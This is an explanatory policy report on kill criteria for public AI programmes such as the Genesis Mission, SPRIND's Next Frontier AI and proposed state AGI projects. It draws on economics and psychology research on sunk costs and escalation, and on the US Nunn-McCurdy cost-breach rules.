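# Kill criteria for large public AI research programmes

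## What are kill criteria, and which public AI programmes could use them?

A kill criterion is a condition under which a programme should end. The people responsible set it in advance, usually before the work begins. Drug companies use kill criteria to decide which candidate medicines to drop. Governments have begun to pay for large artificial intelligence (AI) programmes, and some people propose that the United States go further and build the most advanced AI systems under state control. A written condition alone does not ensure that such a programme would stop if it failed or turned out to be dangerous.

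"Programme" here means the whole public effort, and "project" means one team or contract inside it.

### The parts of a criterion

A hypothetical ministry spends €2 billion over five years on an AI model to help hospital doctors with diagnosis. Under the founding document, the programme ends if, on 30 June 2028, the model correctly diagnoses fewer than 80 per cent of a fixed set of 500 past cases. This rule has only three of the seven parts that a kill criterion needs.

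| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What somebody observes or counts | Share of the 500 cases diagnosed correctly |
| Threshold | The value that counts as failure | Below 80 per cent |
| Date | When the measurement takes place | 30 June 2028 |
| Reviewer | Whoever establishes whether the programme has met the criterion | Missing |
| Decision-maker | Whoever has the power to end the programme | Missing |
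| Default | What happens to the programme if nobody takes a decision | Missing |
| Waiver | A decision to continue although the programme has met the criterion | Missing |

(To "meet" a kill criterion is bad news for the programme.)

On the day, the model scores 71 per cent. This score is the trigger, the measured event that leads to a stop or at least to a termination review, a formal decision on whether the programme continues, changes or ends. Since the document names no reviewer, the ministry turns to the programme's own scientific board. The board confirms the score in October and adds that the next version looks promising. The minister, who launched the programme, asks for a second report by spring. In January the programme receives the next year's money, because the budget law requires payment unless somebody cancels it.

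The programme has met its kill criterion, but the criterion has not fired, because a criterion fires only when it leads to a stop. Nobody broke a rule or had to grant a waiver. Suppose the document had also said that payments lapse on 30 September unless the minister signs a waiver and publishes the reasons. The threshold would be the same, but the programme would end if the minister did nothing. The minister might well sign, but Parliament and the press would at least know who had decided and why.

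### Kinds of criterion and kinds of stop

The hospital example uses a progress criterion, which concerns results, cost or schedule. A safety criterion concerns danger, or a failure to show that the danger is under control. Including that failure is important for AI because the people who build a system may be unable to tell whether it is safe, and a criterion that required proof of danger would let them continue anyway. A more capable model is less likely to trigger a progress criterion but, other things being equal, more likely to trigger a safety criterion, so the most successful programme may be the one that has to stop.

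Either sort can go wrong in two ways. A missed stop lets a programme continue when it should have ended, and a wrongful stop ends one that would have succeeded safely.

Ending a project is much easier than ending a programme. When one team loses its contract, the money can move to another team, and the officials in charge keep their posts and their budget. They may even look more careful. Ending the programme takes away their budget, so a funder that regularly drops weak projects has not yet shown that it could close the programme.

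A pause halts the work but keeps the staff, machines and budget in place for a restart, whereas a termination lets them go. Pauses suit a danger that engineers may be able to fix, but they need a restart condition and a time limit. Without these, the programme may keep costing money while it does nothing, or it may resume when the pressure to resume is strongest, whether or not the danger has been fixed.

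### Public programmes in late 2026

The Genesis Mission is a US effort, led by the Department of Energy, to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 through Executive Order 14363. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), contains no condition for ending the mission or any part of it.

Section 6 deals with evaluation. It requires the Secretary of Energy to report to the President within a year, and every year after that, on six matters:

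- the state of the mission's shared computing platform
- progress in linking the national laboratories and other research partners
- who is using the platform, including students in training
- research results
- partnerships with companies
- any further powers or support that the mission needs

The last item lets the department ask for more each year, and no item requires it to judge whether the mission should continue. The Secretary both runs the mission and reviews it, reporting through the White House budget director and the President's science adviser, who leads the mission across government. The first report was due on 24 November 2026.

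The order does set dates. It gave the Secretary 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one scientific challenge. That wording requires only an attempt, and the order attaches no consequence to failure. Under Section 4, the Secretary revises the list of challenges every year in light of progress, so a challenge could be dropped, but the order sets no threshold for dropping one.

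The mission has meanwhile grown. By July 2026, more than 15 agencies were participating, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of the money is still to come. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's cohort at 297 projects.

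The first place to look for a progress criterion is the mission's stated aim, which *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) gives as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. That aim has a threshold and a rough deadline, but choosing a measure is difficult. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, listed several possible measures for a House committee in December 2025: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the problem-solving ability of the models, and whether scientists adopt them. It gives no threshold for any of these. The first two mostly track what the mission buys, so they would rise with spending even if no discovery followed.

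The mission does have one hard default, because its federal money depends on Congress. This is a poor substitute for a kill criterion, since Congress may decide for reasons unrelated to results. In late November 2026 it had still not passed the 2027 budget. Wilkinson reported that both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft capped Genesis-related work in three of the department's offices at about $468 million. A stopgap law, due to expire on 11 December, kept the department at its 2026 funding level. Such a law lets programmes continue much as before, whether they are good or bad.

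Individual Genesis projects have something closer to a real kill criterion. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes "Phase I" awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. Each project faces a go/no-go decision after six months, which the team can ask to postpone by up to three months. Teams that pass can compete for a "Phase II" award, an estimated $6 million to $15 million over three years. The department expects only a small fraction of teams to win one, and the other projects end.

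The date is clear and the default is to stop, but the threshold is vaguer. Teams must give a quantitative assessment of whether their approach is on course for a "transformative" capability, yet the department gives no figure for what would qualify. The strictest gate also applies where the least money is at stake. The document mentions a midterm review for Phase II projects only as a possibility. The twelve Phase II awards announced in October 2026 came to $159 million, and the largest award in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) was $60 million over three years for work on nuclear energy.

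The form of the contract may help. Inside Government Contracts (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that the department can either reimburse a team's costs, much as with an ordinary grant, or agree a fixed price and pay it as the team completes milestones. If a project on a milestone contract stalls, payments stop without anyone having to cancel it.

Germany has built elimination into a whole programme. SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, runs a 24-month competition for European teams with new approaches to AI. Under the terms in SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI*, up to ten teams receive up to €3 million each in the first stage, up to six receive up to €8 million each in the second, and up to three receive up to €15.5 million each in the third. The maximum awards total €124.5 million, which is consistent with the €125 million in SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier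 AI* (2026). To enter, a team had to propose an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement in some essential respect, such as energy use or the amount of data needed. After each stage, a jury of researchers, founders and investors judges which teams have the greatest potential.

This arrangement has an advantage over a fixed test, because SPRIND does not have to predict in 2026 what a good result will look like in 2028. At least seven of the ten teams will lose their funding by the final stage, and the money for each remaining team rises only after a review. But the jury compares the teams with one another, and SPRIND's published terms contain no fixed pass mark. Most teams would therefore have to go even if all ten did brilliantly, and the best could still advance if all ten did badly, although the words "up to" allow fewer to be promoted. The competition as a whole ends in autumn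 2028, whatever the teams have achieved. South Korea's state-backed project to build a national foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) also eliminates teams in rounds.

These programmes do different kinds of work, which affects the safety criteria they need. Genesis is mainly AI for science, despite the department's talk of "Super Intelligence". Its projects include a simulation of a fusion device and a database of RNA structures, and the teams use advanced models that industry partners supply. However, Zhang also reported $30 million for a consortium that aims to build self-improving models for science and engineering. The dangers most specific to Genesis probably lie in the applications, since its challenges include self-driving laboratories, the prediction of living systems and the design of nuclear weapon components. SPRIND's competition and the South Korean project aim to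 develop general models. SPRIND's competition has frontier ambitions but is well short of frontier scale. The agency plans to help the three winners raise up to €1 billion each afterwards.

### Proposals for a state-run AGI project

A state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive work, would be frontier development in the full sense. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for one modelled on the Manhattan Project. The likelihood is highly uncertain, but there has been one structured attempt to estimate it, a workshop of six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy described in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*. On average they gave a 34 per cent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI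 system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by 2035. The 90 per cent interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent, and discussion hardly changed their views.

The workshop counted a project as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop development and also acquires the finished model. By this definition the government can stop any such project, but the definition does not settle when it would. The participants thought a consortium of laboratories (14 per cent) or a single private contractor (9 per cent) was more likely to build the system than a government laboratory (4 per cent), so a stop would probably have to bind private companies. They also put the chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control such a project at 46 per cent, and in that case few outsiders could check whether it had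 met a kill criterion.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the fullest treatment of stopping in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, without taking a position on whether such a project is a good idea. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scale up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for halting, to leave a margin. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. Extending the halt would require increasingly senior approval, and a board of technical experts would have the final say. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that this power could be used for sabotage, but argues that requiring senior approval after about an hour would limit the damage.

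The design also has checkpoints before and after a model's main training, before the project uses the model internally, and before the model gains access to further systems or data. At each checkpoint, the team must present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting, and the board must approve it by a supermajority. If the team has no convincing case, or the board cannot agree, the model goes no further. Much of this resembles the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves, except that the board's authority would rest on an act of Congress.

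Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models before it becomes possible to train them, and infers that pauses are likely. That seems right if the board applies the standard strictly. However, the detailed procedures cover only pausing. Termination is left as an option, with leaders expected to stay willing to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they receive "compelling evidence" that they cannot do it safely. That principle includes no measure, no date and no limit on how many safety cases may fail first. A project could wait at a checkpoint for years with its staff and computers in place and every reason to try again.

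### Three obstacles

Money already spent can make a kill criterion harder to enforce. People often put more into a failing course of action because they are already committed to it, which is called escalation of commitment. Economists describe a related problem, the soft budget constraint, in which a funder cannot refuse more money once a project has started, and the project's managers can foresee this. Gil now calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor", which is long enough for both problems to arise.

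Reviewers can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests of those they review. This can happen to an outside panel that depends on a programme for its data, its fees or its next appointment. The Genesis order lacks even an outside panel, since the department reports on itself.

For political reasons, a president can also protect a favoured programme that is failing, and a successor can revoke an executive order regardless of its results. A bill introduced in the House in December 2025, which AIP lists as the *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act*, would give the Genesis order the force of law. A later president could then no longer cancel the mission by executive order alone, even if it deserved to end.

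## Why do funders keep paying for failing programmes?

Funders are sometimes right to keep paying. Suppose a ministry has spent €1 billion on an AI system that is running late. Finishing it would take another €1 billion, and the finished system would be worth €1.4 billion to the public. The ministry should never have begun the programme, because the total cost is €600 million more than the system is worth. But the first billion is a sunk cost, which means the ministry can't recover it whatever it does next. It should now finish the system, because it would be paying €1 billion for something worth €1.4 billion, and if it stops it gets nothing.

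### The soft budget constraint

That calculation causes trouble because applicants can make it too. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, used this reasoning to explain the soft budget constraint, a problem the Hungarian economist János Kornai had described in socialist countries, where firms ran up losses because they expected the state to cover them. Most earlier explanations were political, such as governments' wish to avoid unemployment. They showed that a funder who cares only about money can have the same problem.

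In their model, a good project takes one period and a poor one takes two. Applicants know which kind they have, but the funder finds out only after it has spent the first instalment. Applicants also get benefits that the funder cannot take back, such as reputation or experience. To continue the example with invented figures, suppose a weak team gains the equivalent of €50 million if its project is finished and loses €20 million if the ministry stops it halfway. The team will apply unless it thinks the chance of a stop is above five in seven, or about 71 per cent. If the ministry could bind itself to stop every late project, weak teams would not apply and it would never have to stop one. But the team knows that once the first billion is spent, finishing the project will be worth the remaining cost to the ministry, so it applies and the ministry pays for the second period too.

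Dewatripont and Maskin point out that a funder will refinance more readily if it counts everybody's benefit and not only its own return, as a public funder may. A ministry that counted the team's €50 million benefit would spend €1 billion to finish a system worth only €960 million. It also cannot easily threaten the team with penalties, because it needs the same people to complete the work.

The model ends after two periods, but the managers of a real programme can ask for money again. Suppose the second billion runs out and the engineers say they need one more. The ministry again compares €1 billion with €1.4 billion, and again it pays. After four such requests it has spent €5 billion on a system worth €1.4 billion, and reviewers who looked only at the remaining cost would have approved every request. A progress criterion can prevent this by counting total spending, or time since the start.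 This is consistent with ignoring sunk costs, because past overruns are good evidence about whether to believe the team's next estimate, even though the money can't be recovered.

A funder with many projects has another reason to be strict, because a reputation for stopping late programmes can deter similar teams from applying. Stopping the late programme costs the ministry the €400 million it would have gained by finishing, but saves it €600 million if this deters just one similar team. A government with a single AGI project can expect to gain much less from such a reputation, because few similar teams are waiting to apply. The threat to stop is therefore likely to be weakest for the largest programme.

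### Ways to make the threat believable

Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to split the money between funders. Suppose the first funder has only €1 billion, so a late project must find its second billion elsewhere. The finished system is worth more if the first funder supervises the work closely. But the second funder cannot observe that supervision and wants its billion back from the proceeds, so the first funder keeps less of the benefit of supervising and does less of it. If the expected value of the finished system falls from €1.4 billion to €900 million as a result, nobody will pay €1 billion to complete it, and weak teams that foresee this don't apply.

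This remedy is odd because it works by making a rescue less valuable. Dewatripont and Maskin also mention a simpler effect, that funders find it harder to agree on a rescue when there are more of them. Two ministries would only partly reproduce either effect, because both draw on the same treasury and a cabinet can tell both to pay. Two governments, or a government and a company with its own money at stake, would come closer to the model.

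Another remedy is to leave no money for a rescue. In the model, a central funder rescues failing projects partly because it always has more money and, at the extreme, can print it. Germany's SPRIND competition has a published funding maximum for each stage, and its teams compete for the same later awards, so giving a weak team extra money would require taking it from a stronger one or making a new political decision. Such a cap holds only as long as parliament is willing to leave it in place.

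The ministry could also make stopping less wasteful. If it could move the computers, data and staff to other work worth €500 million, stopping would be better than finishing, which gains only €400 million. AI programmes have some advantage here because other researchers can use their computing clusters. By contrast, the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993, left a partly dug tunnel that few people had a use for. But chips lose value quickly, so the advantage shrinks with every year of delay.

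The problem is especially serious in research. Qian and Xu (1992), in *Innovation and financial constraints centralised and decentralised economies*, point out that it is "too early to know" which new ideas are good, so a funder has to start work on them and end the bad ones later. Under central funding, sunk costs and poor information weaken the funder's commitment to ending them, and by the time the funder knows enough, it is "too late to stop".

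Their later article, *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints* (1998), adds that a funder unable to stop projects later will try to screen them more heavily at the start. Its committees then reject some promising ideas and delay others. The loss is greatest when early work is cheap and its outcome very uncertain, as in much AI research. A funder that could credibly stop projects could try more ideas, including some that look doubtful at the proposal stage. The Genesis Mission's small nine-month awards make sense on this view, provided the department ends most of them.

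*Soft Budget Constraint and the Optimal Choices* (2009) applies the same reasoning to private companies to explain why a large firm pays for some research projects alone while several firms share the cost of others. As broad evidence for the theory, Maskin (1996) observes that soft budgets were widespread in the centralised economies of Eastern Europe and much less common in the West. This pattern fits the theory, but the two systems also differed in ideology and much else, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from central funding.

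### Money already spent

None of this explains why people would finish a project that is worth less than its remaining cost. To explain that, psychologists have studied how people react to money they have already spent.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine an airline company developing a plane that radar cannot detect. A rival has just started selling one that is faster and far more economical. Some students read that the company's project was 90 per cent complete and had to decide whether to spend the last $1 million on finishing it. Others decided whether to spend $1 million on starting such a project. Students answered as the company's president in one version and as outsiders in another.

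| Students who chose to spend the money | Project 90 per cent complete | Project not yet begun |
|---|---|---|
| Student is the president | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Student judges from outside | 37 of 58 (64%) | 2 of 37 (5%) |

A public AI programme that a commercial model has overtaken is in a similar position to this company. Having a project under way raised the share in favour by about 60 to 70 percentage points. Being president raised it by only about 10 to 20 points, and Arkes and Blumer drew no firm conclusion about personal involvement because a different experiment showed no effect. If the pattern holds for governments, an outside reviewer would still be far too willing to continue, though less so than the programme's own head.

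The experiment is weakened because the project that had already received money was also nearly finished, and people may like completing things regardless of what they have spent. Arkes and Blumer ruled out another explanation, that students distrusted a plane costing only $1 million. When they raised the price of the new project to $10 million, 10 of 60 students again agreed to start it.

Students with a project under way were also more optimistic, putting its chance of financial success at 41 per cent on average, against 34 per cent among those who had yet to start. The ministry's calculation depends on an estimate of what the finished system will be worth. If past spending inflates that estimate, sunk costs can influence officials even when they believe they are ignoring them.

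Arkes and Blumer's field experiment is more famous but less convincing. They sold theatre season tickets at the full price of $15 or at a discount of $2 or $7, assigned at random. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference disappeared in the second half. The sample was only 54 people, and the first-half result is significant at the usual threshold only with a one-sided test.

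Arkes and Blumer's ski-trip question is weaker still. Of 61 students asked to imagine they had paid for two trips on the same weekend, 33 chose the $100 trip over a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. But when Arkes and Blumer told other students that a radio station was giving them a trip free, 44 of 86 still chose the more expensive one. Perhaps the students took a high price as a sign of quality, in which case the original question had little to do with sunk costs.

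Arkes and Blumer argue that people keep paying because they dislike appearing wasteful. They tested this by asking students to decide for a company owner who was offered a computerised printing press at a bargain price. When the owner had just bought delivery trucks, 77 per cent of students accepted, but only 53 per cent did when the owner had just bought another press, although the bargain press would have been just as large an improvement. For the same reason, a ministry that had built its own AI model might refuse to license a better and cheaper one. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* later repeated Arkes's related experiments and reproduced the results for two of the three scenarios.

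Politicians argue that money already spent is a reason to continue. In 1981, after $1.1 billion had been spent on the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton called stopping it "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". A nuclear industry executive quoted by Arkes and Blumer described a strategy that relied on this reasoning. The aim was to start plants before opponents noticed, because by the time they objected "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

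### Personal responsibility

Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, had earlier proposed a more personal explanation, that people spend more to justify their own mistakes. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Staw asked 240 business students to act as a financial executive at a company with falling income. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive an extra $10 million for research and development. The other half read that somebody else had chosen. All then saw five years of results, good or bad, and divided a further $20 million between the divisions. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average, compared with about $8 million to $9.5 million in the other three groups.

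That result has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 participants, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more to the division that was doing better, and who had chosen it made no detectable difference. Unlike Staw, however, Białek and colleagues did not ask those who made the first choice to justify it in writing. That omission could matter if the need to defend a decision causes the effect, and ministers usually have to defend a programme in public.

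The remaining evidence is mixed. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one failed attempt (the Polish one) and one with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a more recent attempt, was preregistered (the researchers fixed their analysis in advance) and found partial support.

### How strong is the effect in real organisations?

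The evidence for a sunk-cost effect is broader than the evidence for an effect of personal responsibility. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 98 measurements and found clear evidence of the effect. It separates decisions to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions to spend more on an unfinished project, which are the kind that funders of public programmes face. The size of the effect depends on the kind of decision, and in the first kind it fades with time.

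Some people show the sunk-cost effect even when the stakes are real, though most do not. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants work for a lottery ticket, then offered to exchange it for a clearly better one. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse ticket, and attachment to something they already owned explained only about a third of this. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the reverse effect in a task with actual decisions.

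*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and colleagues, covers features of the project, the psychology of the decision-maker, social pressure and the structure of the organisation. Anticipated regret is one of the more important psychological factors. People tend to avoid whichever choice they expect to regret, so it can lead them either to continue or to quit.

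*How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) tested how past mistakes affect escalation, meaning continued investment in a failing project, in two experiments with innovation managers (302 participants in total). Managers who had previously failed to stop a project they should have stopped expected to regret continuing and escalated less, but only if they were not especially concerned with duty and avoiding losses. Among managers who had stopped a project they should have continued, those most focused on gains expected to regret quitting and escalated more. A funding agency could overcorrect in the same way, judging its next programme by its last mistake. If the agency set a threshold for stopping beforehand, the change of standard would at least be visible.

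On the whole, money already spent and closeness to completion seem to be stronger drivers than personal responsibility, although experiments often fail to separate the first two. Little is known about how large these effects are in government departments. Committees, auditors and budget rounds could weaken a bias, while officials' concern for their careers and reputations could strengthen it. A ministry of perfectly rational officials would still face the soft budget constraint, so teaching officials about sunk costs would solve only part of the problem at best.

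Such teaching may not do even that much. Arkes and Blumer gave their ski-trip question to economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester. About a third chose the more expensive trip, about the same share as among psychology students who had never taken economics. This is weak evidence, given the doubts about that question, but Białek and colleagues also found no sign that numerical skill or a reflective style of thinking affected escalation.

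### Remedies that researchers have tested

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several remedies. Setting a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it, helped. So did judging people on how they had made a decision instead of on how it turned out, and making failure less threatening to them. The target is a simple kill criterion. The other two concern what happens to the people who admit that a project has failed, which most kill criteria don't address.

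*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports an experiment with managers on a new product that was losing money. Binding the managers to a stopping rule beforehand reduced their commitment to the product, and so did handing the decision to somebody new. A rule can go out of date, and the people in charge may find a reason to change it. A new decision-maker can take account of fresh information, but Arkes and Blumer's results with outside judges suggest that newcomers also give weight to money already spent. A termination clause could combine the two remedies by automatically moving the decision to someone who did not launch the programme when the programme misses a preset threshold.

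Planning a review can make people less likely to stick to a failing course, even without a rule about the outcome. Doerflinger et al. (2017) asked participants in three experiments to plan to think carefully at a specified critical moment. One experiment used a standard escalation task and the other two used a task based on poker. The plan reduced escalation in all three, which supports putting review dates in a programme's founding document. But the participants could act on their own conclusions, whereas a review board often has to persuade a minister.

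Barton, Duchon and Dunegan found in a working organisation that making different people responsible for the initial and later decisions reduced escalation under some conditions. Lowering the risk that a project would fail, another common recommendation, did not help. Two more recent experiments by Lee and colleagues, summarised by Nickel and colleagues, found that escalation was highest for goals people had set themselves, lower for goals assigned by others and lowest for inherited goals. Responsibility did not explain the pattern, so newcomers may escalate less because they are less attached to the goal itself.

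Banks provide the best evidence from real decisions with large sums at stake. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. When senior managers left, banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off, as one would expect if the old managers had been reluctant to admit their mistakes. But the new managers may also have written off some loans worth keeping, because they could blame early losses on their predecessors and make their own later results look better. A new minister has a similar incentive to end a predecessor's AI programme, so replacing the decision-maker probably means that fewer failing programmes continue but some worthwhile ones are ended.

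### The case for patience

Strict stopping rules can also change which projects people attempt. Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) makes this argument with a model in which a worker chooses between a familiar method and a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it does, the worker learns that it is better and can use it again.

An invented example shows how a kill criterion interferes. A team has two attempts. The familiar method works half the time. The new method has a 50 per cent chance of being useless. If it isn't useless, it works 80 per cent of the time, so its chance of success on the first attempt is 40 per cent. If the new method works on the first attempt, the team uses it again, with an 80 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the team returns to the familiar method.

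| Expected number of successes | Two attempts guaranteed | Programme ends if the first attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 | 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 |
| New method first | 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02 | 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72 |

A team guaranteed two attempts should try the new method, but a team whose programme ends after one failure should choose a safer one. Under the second rule, the funder would see steady results and might never learn that the rule had discouraged the better idea. Manso concludes that a contract to encourage exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay well for later success. The funder may also have to promise to continue in some cases where stopping would look efficient at the time.

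Dewatripont and Maskin reach a similar conclusion about their own remedy. In an extended version of their model, capable teams can choose a slow but very valuable project. Halfway through, the funder cannot distinguish it from a poor project that is running late. If late projects never get more money, capable teams choose quick, modest ones instead.

The ministry example shows roughly when leniency is worthwhile. Suppose a quick project costs €1 billion and is worth €1.5 billion, while a slow, valuable one costs €2 billion and is worth €4 billion. A poor project also costs €2 billion but is worth only €1.4 billion. A strict ministry funds only quick projects from capable teams. A lenient one funds valuable projects from capable teams but also pays for the poor ones. Ignoring changes in supervision, leniency is better if more than about 29 per cent of applicants are capable. If the valuable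 projects are worth only €3 billion, the figure rises to about 55 per cent.

The case for patience is strongest when the possible gain is very large, many applicants are good, and early results are a poor guide to which projects will succeed. This is a reason not to demand finished results from exploratory AI research after six months. A funder can reduce the conflict between being patient and stopping failing projects by using a measure that distinguishes slow progress from no progress. For example, the US energy research agency ARPA-E gives each project its own technical milestones.

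The argument is much weaker against a progress criterion applied late in a programme, because Manso's contract tolerates failure only at the beginning. It also gives little support for relaxing a safety criterion, because failure in these models wastes time and money, and the funder can always afford another attempt. Tolerating failure also doesn't require keeping the programme open. A government could promise the researchers two more years of salary and access to computers for other work, and still close the programme on the date it had set.

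## Do stopping rules written in advance work?

Governments already let some decisions follow automatically from a number. A state pension, for example, may rise each year with a price index without a vote. Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, argued that governments adopt such triggers not only for convenience but also to reduce conflict, bind their successors and avoid blame. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, had already explained that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters notice losses more than gains.

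Closing a large programme attracts blame because the researchers, contractors and towns that lose money know who took it away, while the taxpayers who save a few euros each barely notice. A minister who can point to a rule has some protection from that blame. But a legislature that mainly wants to avoid blame may be just as happy with a rule that looks strict but is easy to waive.

Weaver also identified two common side effects. Once a statistic has automatic consequences, people start to fight over it, and policy can become harmfully rigid. US rules for weapons and spacecraft have had both problems.

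### The Nunn-McCurdy Act

The United States has applied a cost trigger to its major weapons programmes since the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy hoped that publicity would force the Pentagon to control costs. Exceeding the trigger at first required only a report to Congress. In the debate on an early version, Senator John Tower compared this to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*.

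The main measure is cost per unit, which is the total cost of development, construction and procurement divided by the number of units. Suppose the Pentagon plans to buy 100 missiles for $10 billion, or $100 million each. The programme is in "significant" breach if the cost per missile reaches $115 million, and in "critical" breach if it reaches $125 million.

The Pentagon could once postpone a breach by raising the official estimate beforehand. If it raised the estimate to $120 million, the next significant breach would not come until $138 million. Congress therefore used the 2006 defence law to add a second set of thresholds that measure growth from the original estimate. Under these thresholds, eleven programmes that had not been in breach became significant cases immediately.

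| Type of breach | Growth over current estimate | Growth over original estimate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more | The Pentagon reports to Congress |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more | The programme ends unless the Secretary of Defense certifies it |

The presumption that a programme in critical breach will end dates from 2009. The Pentagon must first analyse the causes of the growth and estimate the cost of continuing unchanged, of relaxing the requirements and of reasonable alternatives. The Secretary then has 60 days from the formal cost report to end the programme or to certify four things in writing:

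- the programme is essential to national security
- the Pentagon's director of cost assessment considers the new estimates reasonable
- the programme has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it
- its managers can control further growth

A certified programme still loses its approval for the current stage of development, and the Pentagon must restructure it and approve it again.

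On paper, this rule is close to a complete kill criterion, with a measure, a threshold, a decision-maker, a deadline and a default to stop. Its weakness is the waiver, because the Secretary who grants it runs the department that asked for the weapon, and the director who checks the estimates works for the same Secretary. The first condition for a waiver is also that the weapon is essential to national security, which can be true of a nuclear missile however badly the programme is going. A government would probably make the same argument for a state AGI project.

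The process is also slow. In 1983, the Secretary's certification was due within 97 days after the end of the quarter in which a critical breach occurred. By 2016, that limit had grown to as much as 225 days. The process could take 285 days from when a programme manager had good reason to suspect a breach.

### How often does the Act end a programme?

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says in *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* that the Nunn-McCurdy Act ended only four of the 37 major programmes in breach since 2007. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service, but its report doesn't quite support them.

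The count covers 37 breaches by 31 programmes between 2007 and 2015, with six programmes listed twice. Thirteen of the breaches were classed as "significant", which requires only a report, so including programmes that survived them makes the Act look weaker than it is. One of the four cancellations, that of the Navy Area Defense missile system, took place in 2001, before the period counted.

Of the remaining 24 critical breaches, three (one in eight) ended in cancellation. The cancelled programmes were the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of ground radios.

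Even three cancellations may overstate the rule's effect. The Army's helicopter was cancelled before the presumption of termination existed, and officials might have ended all three programmes without the Act. On the other hand, a count of cancellations misses any programme whose managers kept costs down, or started with an honest estimate, because they feared a breach. Breaches averaged about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). Deterrence could explain part of the fall, but so could tighter budgets, better estimating and fewer new programmes, and few analysts credit the Act.

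The measure has caused the kind of trouble Weaver described. When the Pentagon cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the fixed costs of development were spread over about half as many bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17 per cent and put a reasonably healthy programme in breach. In another case, the Marine Corps cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and its programme manager reportedly said this was done to avoid a critical breach.

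### Sentinel

The Sentinel missile is the largest recent test of the Act. It is meant to replace the Minuteman III, a land-based nuclear missile that the Air Force introduced more than 50 years ago. The original estimate was $77.7 billion (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). By January 2024, when the Pentagon declared a critical breach, the programme was on course to cost about $160 billion, largely because of the silos and launch centres.

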